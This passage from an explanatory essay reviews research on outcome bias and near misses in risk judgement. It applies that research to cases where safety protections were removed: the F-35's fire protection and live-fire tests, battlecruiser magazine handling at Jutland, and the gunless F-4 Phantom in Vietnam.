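Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed, even though only luck separates a near miss from a failure. If the near-miss manager had made a mistake, ratings like these would give nobody a reason to correct it.

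The result fits an older finding called outcome bias, which is judging the quality of a decision by a result the decision-maker could not have known. Outcomes can be fair evidence when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants all the relevant information. In one case, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a heart operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. He or his physician chose to operate. Twenty students rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died.

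In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people online, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis. Each person saw only one outcome. The table gives the average ratings and the effect size *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual ratings.

| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after death | *d* |
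|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The larger effects in the replication may come partly from its design. The students in 1988 saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their first answer. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so it can't separate credit for success from blame for failure.

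Knowing about the bias does not seem to remove it. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias. In the replication, only 44 people took that view, and they also showed the bias (*d* = 0.64, 95 per cent interval 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others thought that the outcome should count, so many people may not regard this as a mistake.

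Medical cases leave some doubt about what the physician knew. Baron and Hershey removed most of that doubt in another experiment by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher when the gamble paid off. When a man declined an 80 per cent chance of $300 and took a certain $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a designer who keeps a backup that turns out not to be needed may look overcautious even though the decision was sound.

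Outcomes also affected whom people would trust. In another experiment, 111 students in a course on decision-making imagined that another student was choosing card decks for them both, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made more sense after a loss, since a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards. But of the 29 participants who read that the student won, 13 became more willing to let the student decide again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

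### Taking more risk after an escape

Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change what people do next, since rating a lucky manager generously does no direct harm. Participants ran a simulated mission day by day, with estimates of how likely its vehicle was to suffer wheel damage. All of them received the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to perceived risk, or how dangerous a situation feels, which can fall while the calculated risk stays the same.

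A reasonable objection to calling this an error is that surviving a hazard can be evidence that the hazard is smaller than people thought. In Baron and Hershey's example, a player who draws a red card from an unknown deck learns something about the deck, but a player who draws one from an ordinary deck that has been counted learns nothing new. Participants who fully believed the stated failure rate were like the player with the counted deck, while those who doubted it had some reason to feel safer.

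A calculation shows how much that doubt could reasonably change their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a storm damages the vehicle 1 time in 5 or 1 time in 20, which makes the average risk 12.5 per cent. The chance of the vehicle then coming through three storms unharmed is 51 per cent at the higher rate (0.8³) and 86 per cent at the lower (0.95³). If it does, Bayes' rule gives the lower rate a probability of about 63 per cent, and the average risk falls to 10.6 per cent. Three storms without damage therefore justify feeling slightly safer, but only a much longer record would justify a large change in behaviour. If the vehicle came through one of the storms with a cracked wheel, the estimate should probably rise.

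Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied responses to hurricanes in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 business students and people interested in risk decided whether to insure a newly bought house against flooding in a hurricane-prone area. One group read nothing about the past, another read about a near miss the year before, and a third read about near misses in several past seasons. A second experiment concerned evacuation. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that near-miss information made both professional risk experts and the general public less inclined to protect themselves.

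Declining insurance resembles removing a safety layer, since both avoid a definite expense now at the risk of a rare loss later. But a householder who skips insurance bears most of the loss, whereas a designer who removes a backup usually exposes other people to it.

### "We coped" and "we almost failed"

Tinsley and colleagues found that near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how people interpret them. When people see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a resilient near miss), they underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions. They take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened (a vulnerable near miss).

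In a hypothetical example, a hurricane passes over two houses and damages neither. The first family remembers that its house withstood the storm. The second finds a fallen tree on the lawn, two metres from a bedroom. When the next warning comes, the first family is more likely to stay than the second, even if both get the same forecast.

Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running an offshore oil rig as a storm approached. Their participants varied in how much they knew about such hazards. Participants' choices depended on whether the account of the earlier event made the possible disaster easy to see. For the press, an entry reading "hand in opening, ram stopped 10 centimetres above it" would probably lead to a different discussion from one reading "curtain operated normally".

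However, taking more precautions doesn't always mean judging the risk better. The fallen tree is evidence that trees near the house can fall, so the second family has partly learned something new. It may also overreact and spend heavily on protection against a danger that remains small. An experiment that compares two descriptions can show which one makes people more cautious, but researchers would need a benchmark for the right amount of precaution to tell which group came closer to it.

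People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people online, that measures this tendency. Scores predicted how respondents reacted to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two engineers can therefore read the same log entry correctly and still disagree about the press.

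### Rare events learned from experience

A record can also mislead people who interpret every event in it correctly. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Some of their participants read the odds of each gamble, while others had to learn them by sampling its payoffs. Those who sampled chose as though rare outcomes mattered less than their true probability warranted. Many had stopped after a few draws, having seen the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict, and they gave more weight to recent draws than to early ones.

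Small samples can lead most people to underestimate a rare risk. If 100 plant managers each run a machine with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident every year, about 82 of them will see no accident in 20 years (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and they may put the risk near zero. The other 18 or so will have seen at least one, which suggests a rate of 1 in 20 or more. The average of all 100 estimates would be about right, at 1 in 100, but about four in five would be too low. If each manager decides alone whether to remove a safety layer, most will have a record that seems to support removing it.

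Giving more weight to recent experience makes this worse. A manager who thinks only of the past five years has a 95 per cent chance of remembering no accident. The manager could correct the error with the exact equation behind the rule of three, but only by treating a clean record as a small sample. By that equation, 20 clean years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14 per cent.

Near misses could supply much of the missing evidence. Suppose each machine has a near miss in one year out of ten on average. After 20 years, about 88 of the 100 managers will have seen at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 18 who have seen an accident. Managers would learn of the danger before anyone was hurt if they read these events as warnings, but would discard their most useful evidence if they read them as successes.

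### Professionals and independent checks

The evidence is mixed on whether training protects engineers and managers from misjudging near misses. NASA staff rated the lucky manager much as students did, and risk experts responded to hurricane near misses much like the public. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in medicine suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias, and other work suggesting that reminding people of their professional identity strengthens it. They also cite a study of real decisions by basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was too narrow to be informative.

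BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of a database of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, rather than pass them off as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the projects. This evidence is closer to real engineering than a questionnaire is, but the leaders' messages were not randomly assigned. Changes in budgets, staff or missions over the two decades could also have affected what people reported.

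Outcome bias has the firmer experimental support. FORRT's replication atlas, in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists the 2023 study as a successful replication of Baron and Hershey. The experiments on missions and hurricanes come largely from Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin. The 2017 questionnaire, by a different team, agrees with those three researchers' account, but it tests whether people differ in how they interpret near misses and does not repeat the original comparisons.

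### From individual judgement to a design decision

In these experiments, researchers varied the outcome or the near-miss information and kept the rest of the case the same. A difference between groups is therefore good evidence of a tendency in individual judgement, but much weaker evidence about any one person. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.10 means that someone who heard of a success will rate the decision higher than someone who heard of a death about 78 per cent of the time. In the card experiment, 67 of the 111 students did not change their willingness to let the other student decide.

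In organisations, analysts estimate failure rates, reviewers question them, and people with different experience argue about the result before a decision is made. Robin Dillon, writing on PreventionWeb, names group decisions as a subject for further research. It is unclear whose interpretation will prevail if some members of a group have had resilient near misses and others vulnerable ones. Review may correct one person's complacency, but reviewers who know that the last ten tests went well are open to the same bias, so they can make the same mistake.

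An experiment can't establish that a misread near miss led a particular organisation to remove a layer. The engineers may have had good data, or the organisation may have removed the layer to meet a deadline, whatever anyone thought of the risk. Evidence for the psychological explanation has to come from the organisation's own records. The strongest evidence would be a written risk estimate that fell after a near miss even though nobody had changed the design or learned anything new about the cause. Investigators of the space shuttle *Challenger* accident could look for this because engineers had documented damage to the O-ring seals flight by flight.

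## Live-fire tests of the F-35 after its fire protection was removed

The managers of the F-35 fighter programme also had yearly written assessments of the risk of fire, and they did not change the design as the assessments grew worse. The F-35 is a single-engine stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B for short take-offs and vertical landings, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. By 2008, the managers had removed most of the equipment meant to stop a fire after an enemy hit, chiefly to save weight. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of their developers, objected repeatedly. Testers later fired at an F-35 and started fires of the kind the equipment was meant to stop.

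### How the removed parts worked

A fighter's fuel tanks sit next to dry bays, which are spaces that hold wiring, pipes and machinery. A shell fragment that passes through a tank into a dry bay lets fuel spray in and can ignite the fuel. A dry-bay fire suppression system detects the flash and releases an extinguishing agent before the fire spreads. The F-35 design had six of these systems, and the programme office removed five, leaving only the one that protects the integrated power plant's bay.

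The F-35 cools its electronics with polyalphaolefin (PAO), a flammable oil. Pipes carry the oil through much of the airframe, including just below the cockpit. A shutoff valve detects a leak and stops the flow, so a fire soon runs out of coolant. According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2012 report, *F-35 JSF*, removing the coolant valves saved 2 pounds (0.9 kilograms).

The F-35 also uses its fuel as hydraulic fluid to move the engine's exhaust nozzle. This "fueldraulic" system puts a lot of fuel pipe around the rear of the engine. The original design included fuses, which are valves that close when damage further down the line makes the fuel flow too fast. Removing them saved 9 pounds (4.1 kilograms).

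The valves and fuses together weighed 11 pounds, about 0.04 per cent of the F-35A's weight, which the programme estimated at 29,098 pounds in November 2012. Press reports in 2010 put the saving from all the removals, including the dry-bay systems, at 11 pounds and $1.4 million per aircraft. The weight figure must be too low, because the valves and fuses alone weighed that much.

The programme also dropped a less-discussed part, a liner in one of the fuel tanks that limited how much fuel could leak into the engine after a hit. Testers fired at the tank with and without the liner, a direct comparison that designers seldom have. Without the liner, large amounts of fuel leaked into the engine, and DOT&E concluded that it worked.

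### A decision made before the main tests

DOT&E's reports are inconsistent about when the dry-bay systems were removed. The 2012 report dates the removal of these systems, the valves and the fuses to 2008. But according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2007, which ended in September 2007, five of the six systems had already been removed. That report also repeated a recommendation from the year before to test how the aircraft would fare with only one system, so the removal was at least under discussion by fiscal 2006.

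The programme most likely removed the dry-bay systems by 2007 and the fuses and valves in 2008. In 2007, it was still considering whether to drop the fuses and valves. By the time of DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2008, the programme's steering board had approved removing the fuses and put off a decision on installing the coolant valves. In 2012, however, DOT&E described the board's 2008 decision on the valves as a removal too. Either way, the production design had no coolant valve.

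The steering board approved the 2008 changes as "an acceptable system trade to balance weight, cost, and risk", in DOT&E's words. It accepted more risk in return for a lighter and cheaper aircraft. Its reason differs from the plant engineer's in the light-curtain example because it did not rely on good test results or a long record without fires. Such a trade can be legitimate if the people making it know roughly how much risk they are accepting.

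They did not yet have the best evidence on that point. Tests designed to measure the danger by firing at a complete aircraft were planned for fiscal 2010. The available evidence suggested that the danger was greater than expected. DOT&E reported in 2007 that fragments passing through the aircraft's composite skin were more likely to start fires than predicted. In 2008, it added that a hit on the high-voltage wiring could cause short circuits, making a fire more likely if fuel was leaking nearby.

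DOT&E began objecting before the board made its decision. In 2007, the Pentagon's director of live-fire testing sent the programme office a memo urging it to reconsider removing the dry-bay systems. That year's report recommended putting back the five systems and the tank liner, and keeping the valves and fuses. In 2008, DOT&E asked the programme to restore some way to limit fueldraulic leaks and to consider coolant valves for all three versions.

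Michael Gilmore, then head of DOT&E, raised the objection with the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2010. According to *JSF Faces Fire Risk*, an article from the defence news site DoDBuzz, he testified that hits on fuel tanks had caused sustained fires in the tests so far. He was also worried about "safety-related" fires, which start without enemy action. In written answers to Congress later that spring, he said that the office did not consider the removals prudent and that fires from enemy hits caused about a quarter of combat aircraft losses.

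The parts removed from the F-35 guarded against fire after a hit or a leak. The board justified removing them by the weight and money saved, and no complete aircraft had been tested without them. Nothing replaced them, although the aircraft still had stealth, one dry-bay system and a system that filled the space above the fuel with nitrogen.

### What happened when testers fired at the aircraft

DOT&E's 2012 report covers the first two of eight planned series of tests on whole systems. In the first series, testers fired at the first F-35A to fly, which predated the weight-saving changes. They aimed at parts of the flight controls and the electrical system, both of which have backups. The systems reconfigured themselves after the damage and kept working, with no obvious effect on the aircraft's ability to stay in controlled flight. The redundancy therefore worked, though DOT&E was still checking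 whether the tests had properly explored some kinds of damage, such as arcing between high-voltage and signal wires.

Another test in the same series ruptured a coolant pipe just below the cockpit. The coolant leaked at 2.2 gallons (8.3 litres) a minute and burned in a sustained fire. The programme judged that a similar hit in flight would probably incapacitate the pilot at once and destroy the aircraft. The backups in the flight controls would help little, because the aircraft has only one pilot.

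The test aircraft, like the production design, had no coolant shutoff valve. But an ordinary valve might not have helped. According to DOT&E, the shutoff systems on other aircraft typically act when a leak reaches 6 gallons a minute, nearly three times the rate in the test. An effective valve on the F-35 would have to act on leaks as small as 2 gallons a minute without causing too many false alarms. If it shut off a healthy line by mistake, the electronics could lose their cooling in flight.

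In a third test, fragments damaged the fueldraulic system and the leaking fuel burned. This early aircraft still had the fuses that the steering board had cut from the production design, but the leak was too small to make them close, and the fire kept burning.

The fueldraulic test confirmed that fuel lines at the back of the engine were a fire risk, as DOT&E had warned. But it also showed that the 9 pounds of fuses would have made no difference to this fire. A defender of their removal could fairly argue that the programme had given up less protection than its critics supposed, though the fuses might still have stopped larger leaks.

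The programme's engineers could have gone on believing that the coolant was protected if the programme had kept ordinary coolant valves and never fired at a pipe. They could also have blamed the fueldraulic fire on removing the fuses if they had tested only an aircraft without them.

The second series covered the F-35B's lift fan, which helps hold the aircraft up during a vertical landing. Damage to the fan caused no measurable loss of performance, and neither the aircraft's systems nor the pilot would have detected it. But testers shot the fan while it was stationary, then ran it up to simulate a landing. They did not fire at the inner part of a spinning blade, where failure was more likely, because that could have destroyed equipment they needed for later tests.

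One of the remaining layers also had faults. The F-35 pumps nitrogen-enriched air into its fuel tanks to keep oxygen too low for an explosion. Tests in 2009 showed that this system could not keep oxygen low enough during some critical parts of a mission, such as dives, when the tanks drew in fresh air. The faults left the aircraft exposed to lightning as well as enemy fire, and pilots were not allowed to fly within 25 miles of known lightning conditions. The programme was redesigning the system in 2012. Even without these faults, the system would not have put out a coolant fire below the cockpit, because it guards against explosions inside the tanks.

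### What a 25 per cent rise in vulnerability means

Combat survivability analysts divide the risk to an aircraft into susceptibility, the chance that an enemy weapon hits it, and vulnerability, the chance that it is lost if hit. Stealth, speed and jamming reduce susceptibility, while fire suppression, armour and backup controls reduce vulnerability.

DOT&E reported in 2012 that removing the protection from the coolant and fueldraulic systems had raised the F-35's vulnerability by 25 per cent. The figure came from a computer model, the Computation of Vulnerable Area Tool. Models of this kind multiply the exposed area of each aircraft part by the chance that a hit there destroys the aircraft, then add up the results.

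Suppose an aircraft presents 40 square metres to a gunner and one hit in five destroys it, so its vulnerable area is 8 square metres. If removing some of its fire protection increases that area by 25 per cent, to 10 square metres, one hit in four destroys it. The chance of loss after a hit rises from 20 to 25 per cent, which is a relative increase of a quarter but only five percentage points.

Time magazine said that cutting 11 pounds had made the aircraft 25 per cent more vulnerable to "exploding in mid-air, and other unfavorable outcomes". The weight is right, but the 25 per cent comes from a model that estimates the chance of losing the aircraft in any way, and most of the fires in question would not begin with an explosion. The figure also leaves out the removal of the dry-bay systems, so all the removals together probably had a larger effect.

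The figure would also be too high if the model assumed that the fuses would stop leaks like the one they failed to stop in the test. The programme's wider analysis of missile warheads relied on tests with single fragments, but a real warhead throws out many. DOT&E gave the example of several small fuel leaks, none of them fatal alone, that together stop an aircraft from getting home.

The programme required the F-35 to be less vulnerable than comparable older aircraft. Without the fuses, valves and dry-bay systems, it did not meet this requirement, which covered four threats: two types of fragment, a 30-millimetre explosive shell and a shoulder-launched missile. All three versions failed against the shell, and the F-35A and F-35C also failed against both types of fragment. The F-35B did better against fragments, mainly because it carries less fuel and the lift fan shields part of the aircraft.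 DOT&E concluded that restoring all three kinds of protection could allow every version to meet the requirement for all four threats.

The programme did not take up that suggestion in full. At the end of 2012, its engineers were looking for a coolant valve that could detect small leaks, and the programme office would decide whether to install it based on cost, effectiveness and practicality. The office had accepted the extra risk from the fueldraulic system and was not considering putting the fuses back. DOT&E persuaded the programme to reconsider the valve, the lightest part, only after a test had set fire to the coolant.

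### The case for the trade

Defenders of the removals can argue that vulnerability is only half of the calculation. An aircraft is lost to enemy fire only if something hits it and the hit is fatal, so

chance of loss = chance of a hit × chance of loss after a hit

A 25 per cent rise in the chance that a hit is fatal is offset by a 20 per cent fall in the chance of being hit, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. Suppose an enemy hits the aircraft on one mission in 500 and one hit in five is fatal, so the aircraft is lost on one mission in 2,500. After the removals, one hit in four is fatal, and the loss rate rises to one mission in 2,000. If the enemy could hit the aircraft on only one mission in 625, the loss rate would return to one in 2,500.

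Stealth can make the requirement that the F-35 be less vulnerable than older aircraft seem largely irrelevant. Suppose that stealth means the F-35 is hit half as often as the aircraft it replaces, and that the two would be equally vulnerable if the F-35 had kept its fire protection. If removing that protection makes the F-35 25 per cent more vulnerable, its chance of loss would be 0.5 × 1.25, or about 63 per cent of the older aircraft's. A pilot would still be safer in the unprotected F-35, and a commander who cares about bringing pilots home should care about the overall chance of loss, however it is reduced.

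The calculation is correct, but it compares the wrong aircraft. The programme could have kept the fire protection on the stealthy aircraft, whose chance of loss would then have been 50 per cent of the older one's. The trade is justified only if the removals themselves caused the 20 per cent fall in hits. Taking 11 pounds off a 29,000-pound aircraft cannot plausibly make it that much harder to hit.

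The better defence of the removal is that weight accumulates. If managers make an exception for every useful part that weighs only a few pounds, the aircraft ends up too heavy. In November 2012, the F-35A was only 273 pounds below the limit it had to meet by January 2015, and DOT&E itself urged the programme to keep managing weight rigorously. Air forces and navies had previously given up protection for speed or firepower for similar reasons. But the 11 pounds saved were only 4 per cent of the remaining margin, and a general need to save weight does not justify removing these particular parts. The programme would have to show that every other way of saving 11 pounds would have harmed safety or performance more, which may be true.

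The financial argument is more convincing, at least on rough figures. Time reported a planned purchase of 2,457 aircraft for $396 billion, or about $161 million each. Saving $1.4 million on each would save $3.4 billion in total, about the price of 21 aircraft. If the removals raise losses after a hit by a quarter, the fleet would lose 21 extra aircraft only if the enemy would otherwise have destroyed about 85, or 3.5 per cent of the fleet. The removals save money if the enemy would otherwise have destroyed fewer than that over the fleet's whole life.

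Several things could shift that threshold. The $161 million includes development costs, so replacing a lost aircraft might cost less, which would favour the removals. But the $1.4 million saving includes the dry-bay systems while the 25 per cent figure does not, so the true number of extra losses would be higher. The calculation also puts no value on pilots, who are particularly endangered by coolant burning under the cockpit. Someone who expects few wars against capable enemies could still reasonably accept the trade on cost, but that judgement would depend on a forecast of future wars, which the programme's tests could not provide.

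Such a bet is risky because susceptibility depends partly on the enemy. An opponent can buy better radars, study the aircraft's habits or wait for it to fly low, and a chance of one in 625 can become one in 300 even if the aircraft stays the same. Vulnerability is more stable because it depends mostly on how the aircraft is built and what hits it. An aircraft that relies almost entirely on not being hit has little other protection if the enemy learns to hit it. Stealth also can't prevent a fire from a coolant pipe that leaks through ordinary wear, which is the kind of fire Gilmore had in mind when he spoke of safety.

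### The aircraft damaged over Iran in 2026

Iranian ground fire seems to have damaged an F-35A over Iran during Operation Epic Fury, the military operations against Iran that the United States began in coordination with Israel on 28 February 2026. An article of 19 March reported the damage, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the jet among 81 American aircraft, including drones, that were reportedly lost or damaged.

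The Pentagon's inspector general published a first report on the operation on 14 September, covering events up to the end of June, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury (OEF)*. ABNA24's *Pentagon Watchdog Confirms F-35 Damaged by 'Enemy Fire' Over Iran* reports that the inspector general attributed the damage to the F-35 to "enemy fire". ABNA24 is an Iranian news agency and hardly neutral, but that wording is consistent with the Congressional Research Service's account. ABNA24 also reports that American commanders had earlier said only that the aircraft made an emergency landing after a combat mission and that the pilot was safe, while Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed that it had very probably crashed.

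It is less clear whether the aircraft counts as lost. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* listed it as damaged. In September, the Congressional Budget Office sent lawmakers a letter on the cost of the war. A table in the letter lists one F-35A among combat losses, according to *Relatório dos EUA revela perda inédita de um F-35A em combate* (2026), from the Brazilian aviation site Cavok Brasil. The site added that it was still uncertain whether the aircraft would return to service.

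The CBO's listing is weaker evidence than it looks. The Pentagon did not answer the CBO's requests for information, so its analysts worked from government databases and public reports, according to Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026). Scripps News' *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft* reports that the inspector general took some aircraft numbers from earlier reports by the Congressional Research Service, which now cites the inspector general. If all three bodies repeat the same press report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

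The Congressional Research Service's entry also leaves out where the weapon struck, whether anything burned and what fire protection the aircraft carried. There is therefore no basis for linking the damage to the parts removed by 2008, or for treating the pilot's safe return as proof that removing them was justified. The event can be described in either of the two ways that Tinsley and colleagues discuss, as a hit the F-35 survived or as the near loss of the aircraft.

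One hit is almost useless as a measure of vulnerability. By the exact equation behind the rule of three, an aircraft that survives its only hit could still have a chance of loss of up to 95 per cent per hit. The programme's own analysis counted an aircraft as surviving a hit if it could fly for another 55 minutes, long enough to get back to friendly lines. By that test, an F-35 that lands safely has survived even if the Air Force later scraps it. Engineers could learn much more by examining the airframe, tracing which pipes and wires the fragments cut and looking for signs of fire around them.

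## Wartime records: guns and magazine precautions given up

The F-35 has one reported hit, but earlier wars left records of hundreds of ships and aircraft in action, some of them without a protection that crews or designers had given up. These records have an advantage over tests because the enemy was trying to win, but nobody varied one factor at a time. They cover British battlecruisers in 1916, American fighters over Vietnam, American bombers over Tokyo in 1945, and British night bombers whose gun turrets some analysts wanted to remove.

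### Cordite and flash at Jutland

On 31 May 1916, the British battlecruisers *Indefatigable*, *Queen Mary* and *Invincible* blew up while fighting the German fleet at Jutland, in the North Sea. Battlecruisers carried guns as large as a battleship's but had less armour, which made them faster. Each ship had taken only a few hits, and almost nobody aboard survived. According to the Naval Historical Review, the three explosions caused well over half of the 6,097 British deaths in the battle.

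A turret of that period stood on an armoured tube that ran deep into the ship. The magazine at the bottom held tons of cordite, the propellant for the shells, packed in silk bags. Men in a handling room next to the magazine loaded the bags into a hoist, which carried them up to the guns. A German shell that burst in the turret could ignite the bags there and send flame and hot gas down the hoist. If there were few bags along the way and the magazine door was shut, the turret's crew would probably die but the ship could survive. If bags were stacked below and the door was open, the fire could spread from pile to pile into the magazine. Cordite usually burns without exploding in the open, but in a closed steel room the gas pressure rises until it bursts the hull.

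British crews had set these precautions aside to fire faster. At Dogger Bank in January 1915, Admiral David Beatty's battlecruisers sank one German ship, but three German battlecruisers escaped. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, reports that Beatty blamed his ships' slow rate of fire. He wanted them to open fire early and keep firing quickly, both to score hits and to distract the German gunners. The British had little confidence in their aim at long range, so they expected to need more ammunition. They put extra cordite in the handling rooms and other spaces meant to block flash. *Battleship Design and Anti Flash* adds that crews left anti-flash doors open in action.

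Beatty's reasoning resembles the stealth argument for the F-35, with fast firing in place of stealth as the way to take fewer hits.

The German navy took a different lesson from Dogger Bank. A British shell had struck the aftermost turret of the battlecruiser *Seydlitz*, and hot fragments set fire to the charges inside. The fire spread down to the handling room and through a connecting door to the next turret, burning out both turrets and killing about 160 men, but the crew flooded the magazines and the ship got home. The Germans then limited the number of charges outside the magazines and improved the flash doors. At Jutland, British shells burned out turrets on *Seydlitz* and *Derfflinger*, but no German battlecruiser blew up.

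British officers didn't know how close *Seydlitz* had come to exploding. Their own experience at Dogger Bank was more comforting, because Beatty's flagship *Lion* had survived heavy damage. They did know that cordite was dangerous, since the battleship *Bulwark* had blown up at her moorings in November 1914.

The precautions were meant to stop a turret fire from reaching a magazine. Beatty set them aside for gunnery reasons, which had no bearing on how a fire would spread. Nobody had tested how a fire would behave in a fully stocked turret with the doors open, and the only substitute for the barrier was the expectation that the Germans would shoot less accurately.

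*Lion* is the closest thing to a comparison. Before Jutland, her chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had restored strict limits on the number of charges kept outside the magazine. During the battle, a German shell wrecked one of her turrets. Major Francis Harvey of the Royal Marines, mortally wounded, ordered the crew to close the magazine doors and flood the magazine. Charges in the turret later caught fire and the flash killed the men below, but the magazine did not explode. *Lion* used the same propellant as *Queen Mary* and had similar armour, so better handling probably saved her. But this is only one ship, and the flooding may have mattered more than Grant's limits.

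Historians still disagree about how much the handling of cordite was to blame. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* reports that investigators after the battle reached no agreement, and that the historian Nicholas Lambert concluded in 1998 that the cause was stacking cordite in the turrets to raise the rate of fire. Other historians emphasise the propellant itself, because British cordite tended to flare up more violently than the German equivalent. The Naval Historical Review's list of warships lost to explosions gives this view some support. It includes *Bulwark*, *Natal* and *Vanguard*, which all blew up in harbour while not under fire, though the inquiry into *Vanguard* found no definite cause. Thin armour, another long-standing explanation, could explain why shells got into British turrets, but German turrets also burned and their ships survived.

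These explanations are less opposed than they look, because each concerns a different step in the same sequence:

chance that a hit destroys the ship = chance that it starts a fire in the turret × chance that the fire reaches the magazine × chance that the magazine then explodes

Armour mainly affects the first term, handling the second and propellant the third. A large enough improvement in any of them might have saved the ships, so evidence that handling mattered isn't evidence that armour and propellant didn't. Handling was the only one of the three that crews could have improved without new ships or a new propellant.

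### A fighter built for missiles

The F-4 Phantom entered service with the US Navy in December 1960 without a built-in gun. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2010), a thesis by an American fighter pilot, traces this to tests of the radar-guided Sparrow missile in August 1955, which persuaded Navy engineers that missiles were better. One early version of the design had four 20-millimetre cannon, but the engineers had dropped them by 1957. Missiles weighed less, let the aircraft stay further from the enemy and spared the crew the difficult manoeuvring that a gun requires.

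The engineers expected the F-4 to meet Soviet bombers flying high and straight, too far from home to have fighter escorts. Both the Navy and the Air Force therefore tested their missiles mostly against targets that did not manoeuvre. The Air Force, which also bought the F-4, planned 46 Sparrow shots for a trial in 1964. It launched four, and none gave a useful result because the scoring equipment failed. The trial report still called the aircraft's air-to-air capability "somewhat apparent". General William Momyer told a colonel who argued for a gun that the F-4 would get one "over my dead body".

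The gun would have protected crews when an enemy was too close for a missile or a missile failed. The tests did try missiles without help from a gun, a check often omitted before a safety layer is removed, but they used the wrong targets. They led crews to expect that 71 per cent of Sparrows and 68 per cent of heat-seeking Sidewinders would hit.

Results in Vietnam were far worse. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, gives missile hit rates for Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. Only 27 of 340 Sparrows (8 per cent) and 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16 per cent) hit.

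Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), by a team under Captain Frank Ault, suggests that less than half of the gap arose because enemy MiG fighters turned sharply, whereas the test targets had flown straight. The team divided a Sparrow shot into stages and estimated how often each one succeeded.

| Stage of a Sparrow shot | Tests of new missiles | Fleet test firings | Combat |
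|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Rocket motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All stages succeed | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The overall success rate fell by a factor of 2.5 between tests of new missiles and fleet tests in the United States, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat. Maintenance probably explains much of the first drop. Missiles were repeatedly moved on and off carrier decks, and until July 1968 the Navy had no programme for overhauling the missile control system on its F-4Bs. If combat crews had fired as correctly as crews in the fleet tests, their success rate would have risen only from 13 to about 18 per cent.

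Combat also created a need for short-range weapons, which the tests had not taken into account. Crews usually had to identify a target by eye to avoid shooting down their own side, so they lost the advantage of the Sparrow's long range. The missiles needed about 3,000 feet (900 metres) to work safely, roughly the distance at which a cannon becomes effective. MiG pilots learned to exploit this minimum range. Fino cites an Air Force study which found that F-4s had chances to fire a cannon in 23 of 29 fights with MiGs.

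Early success had made this harder to see. On 10 July 1965, Air Force F-4s fired eight Sidewinders and shot down two MiG-17s, their first victories of the war. One crew's radar had failed and two of its missiles had not launched, but the flight leader described the fight as "a schoolbook exercise". Several of the airmen saw no need for a gun, and one warned that it would tempt crews into slow, turning fights that favoured the MiGs, which was the overcompensation that Sagan worried about.

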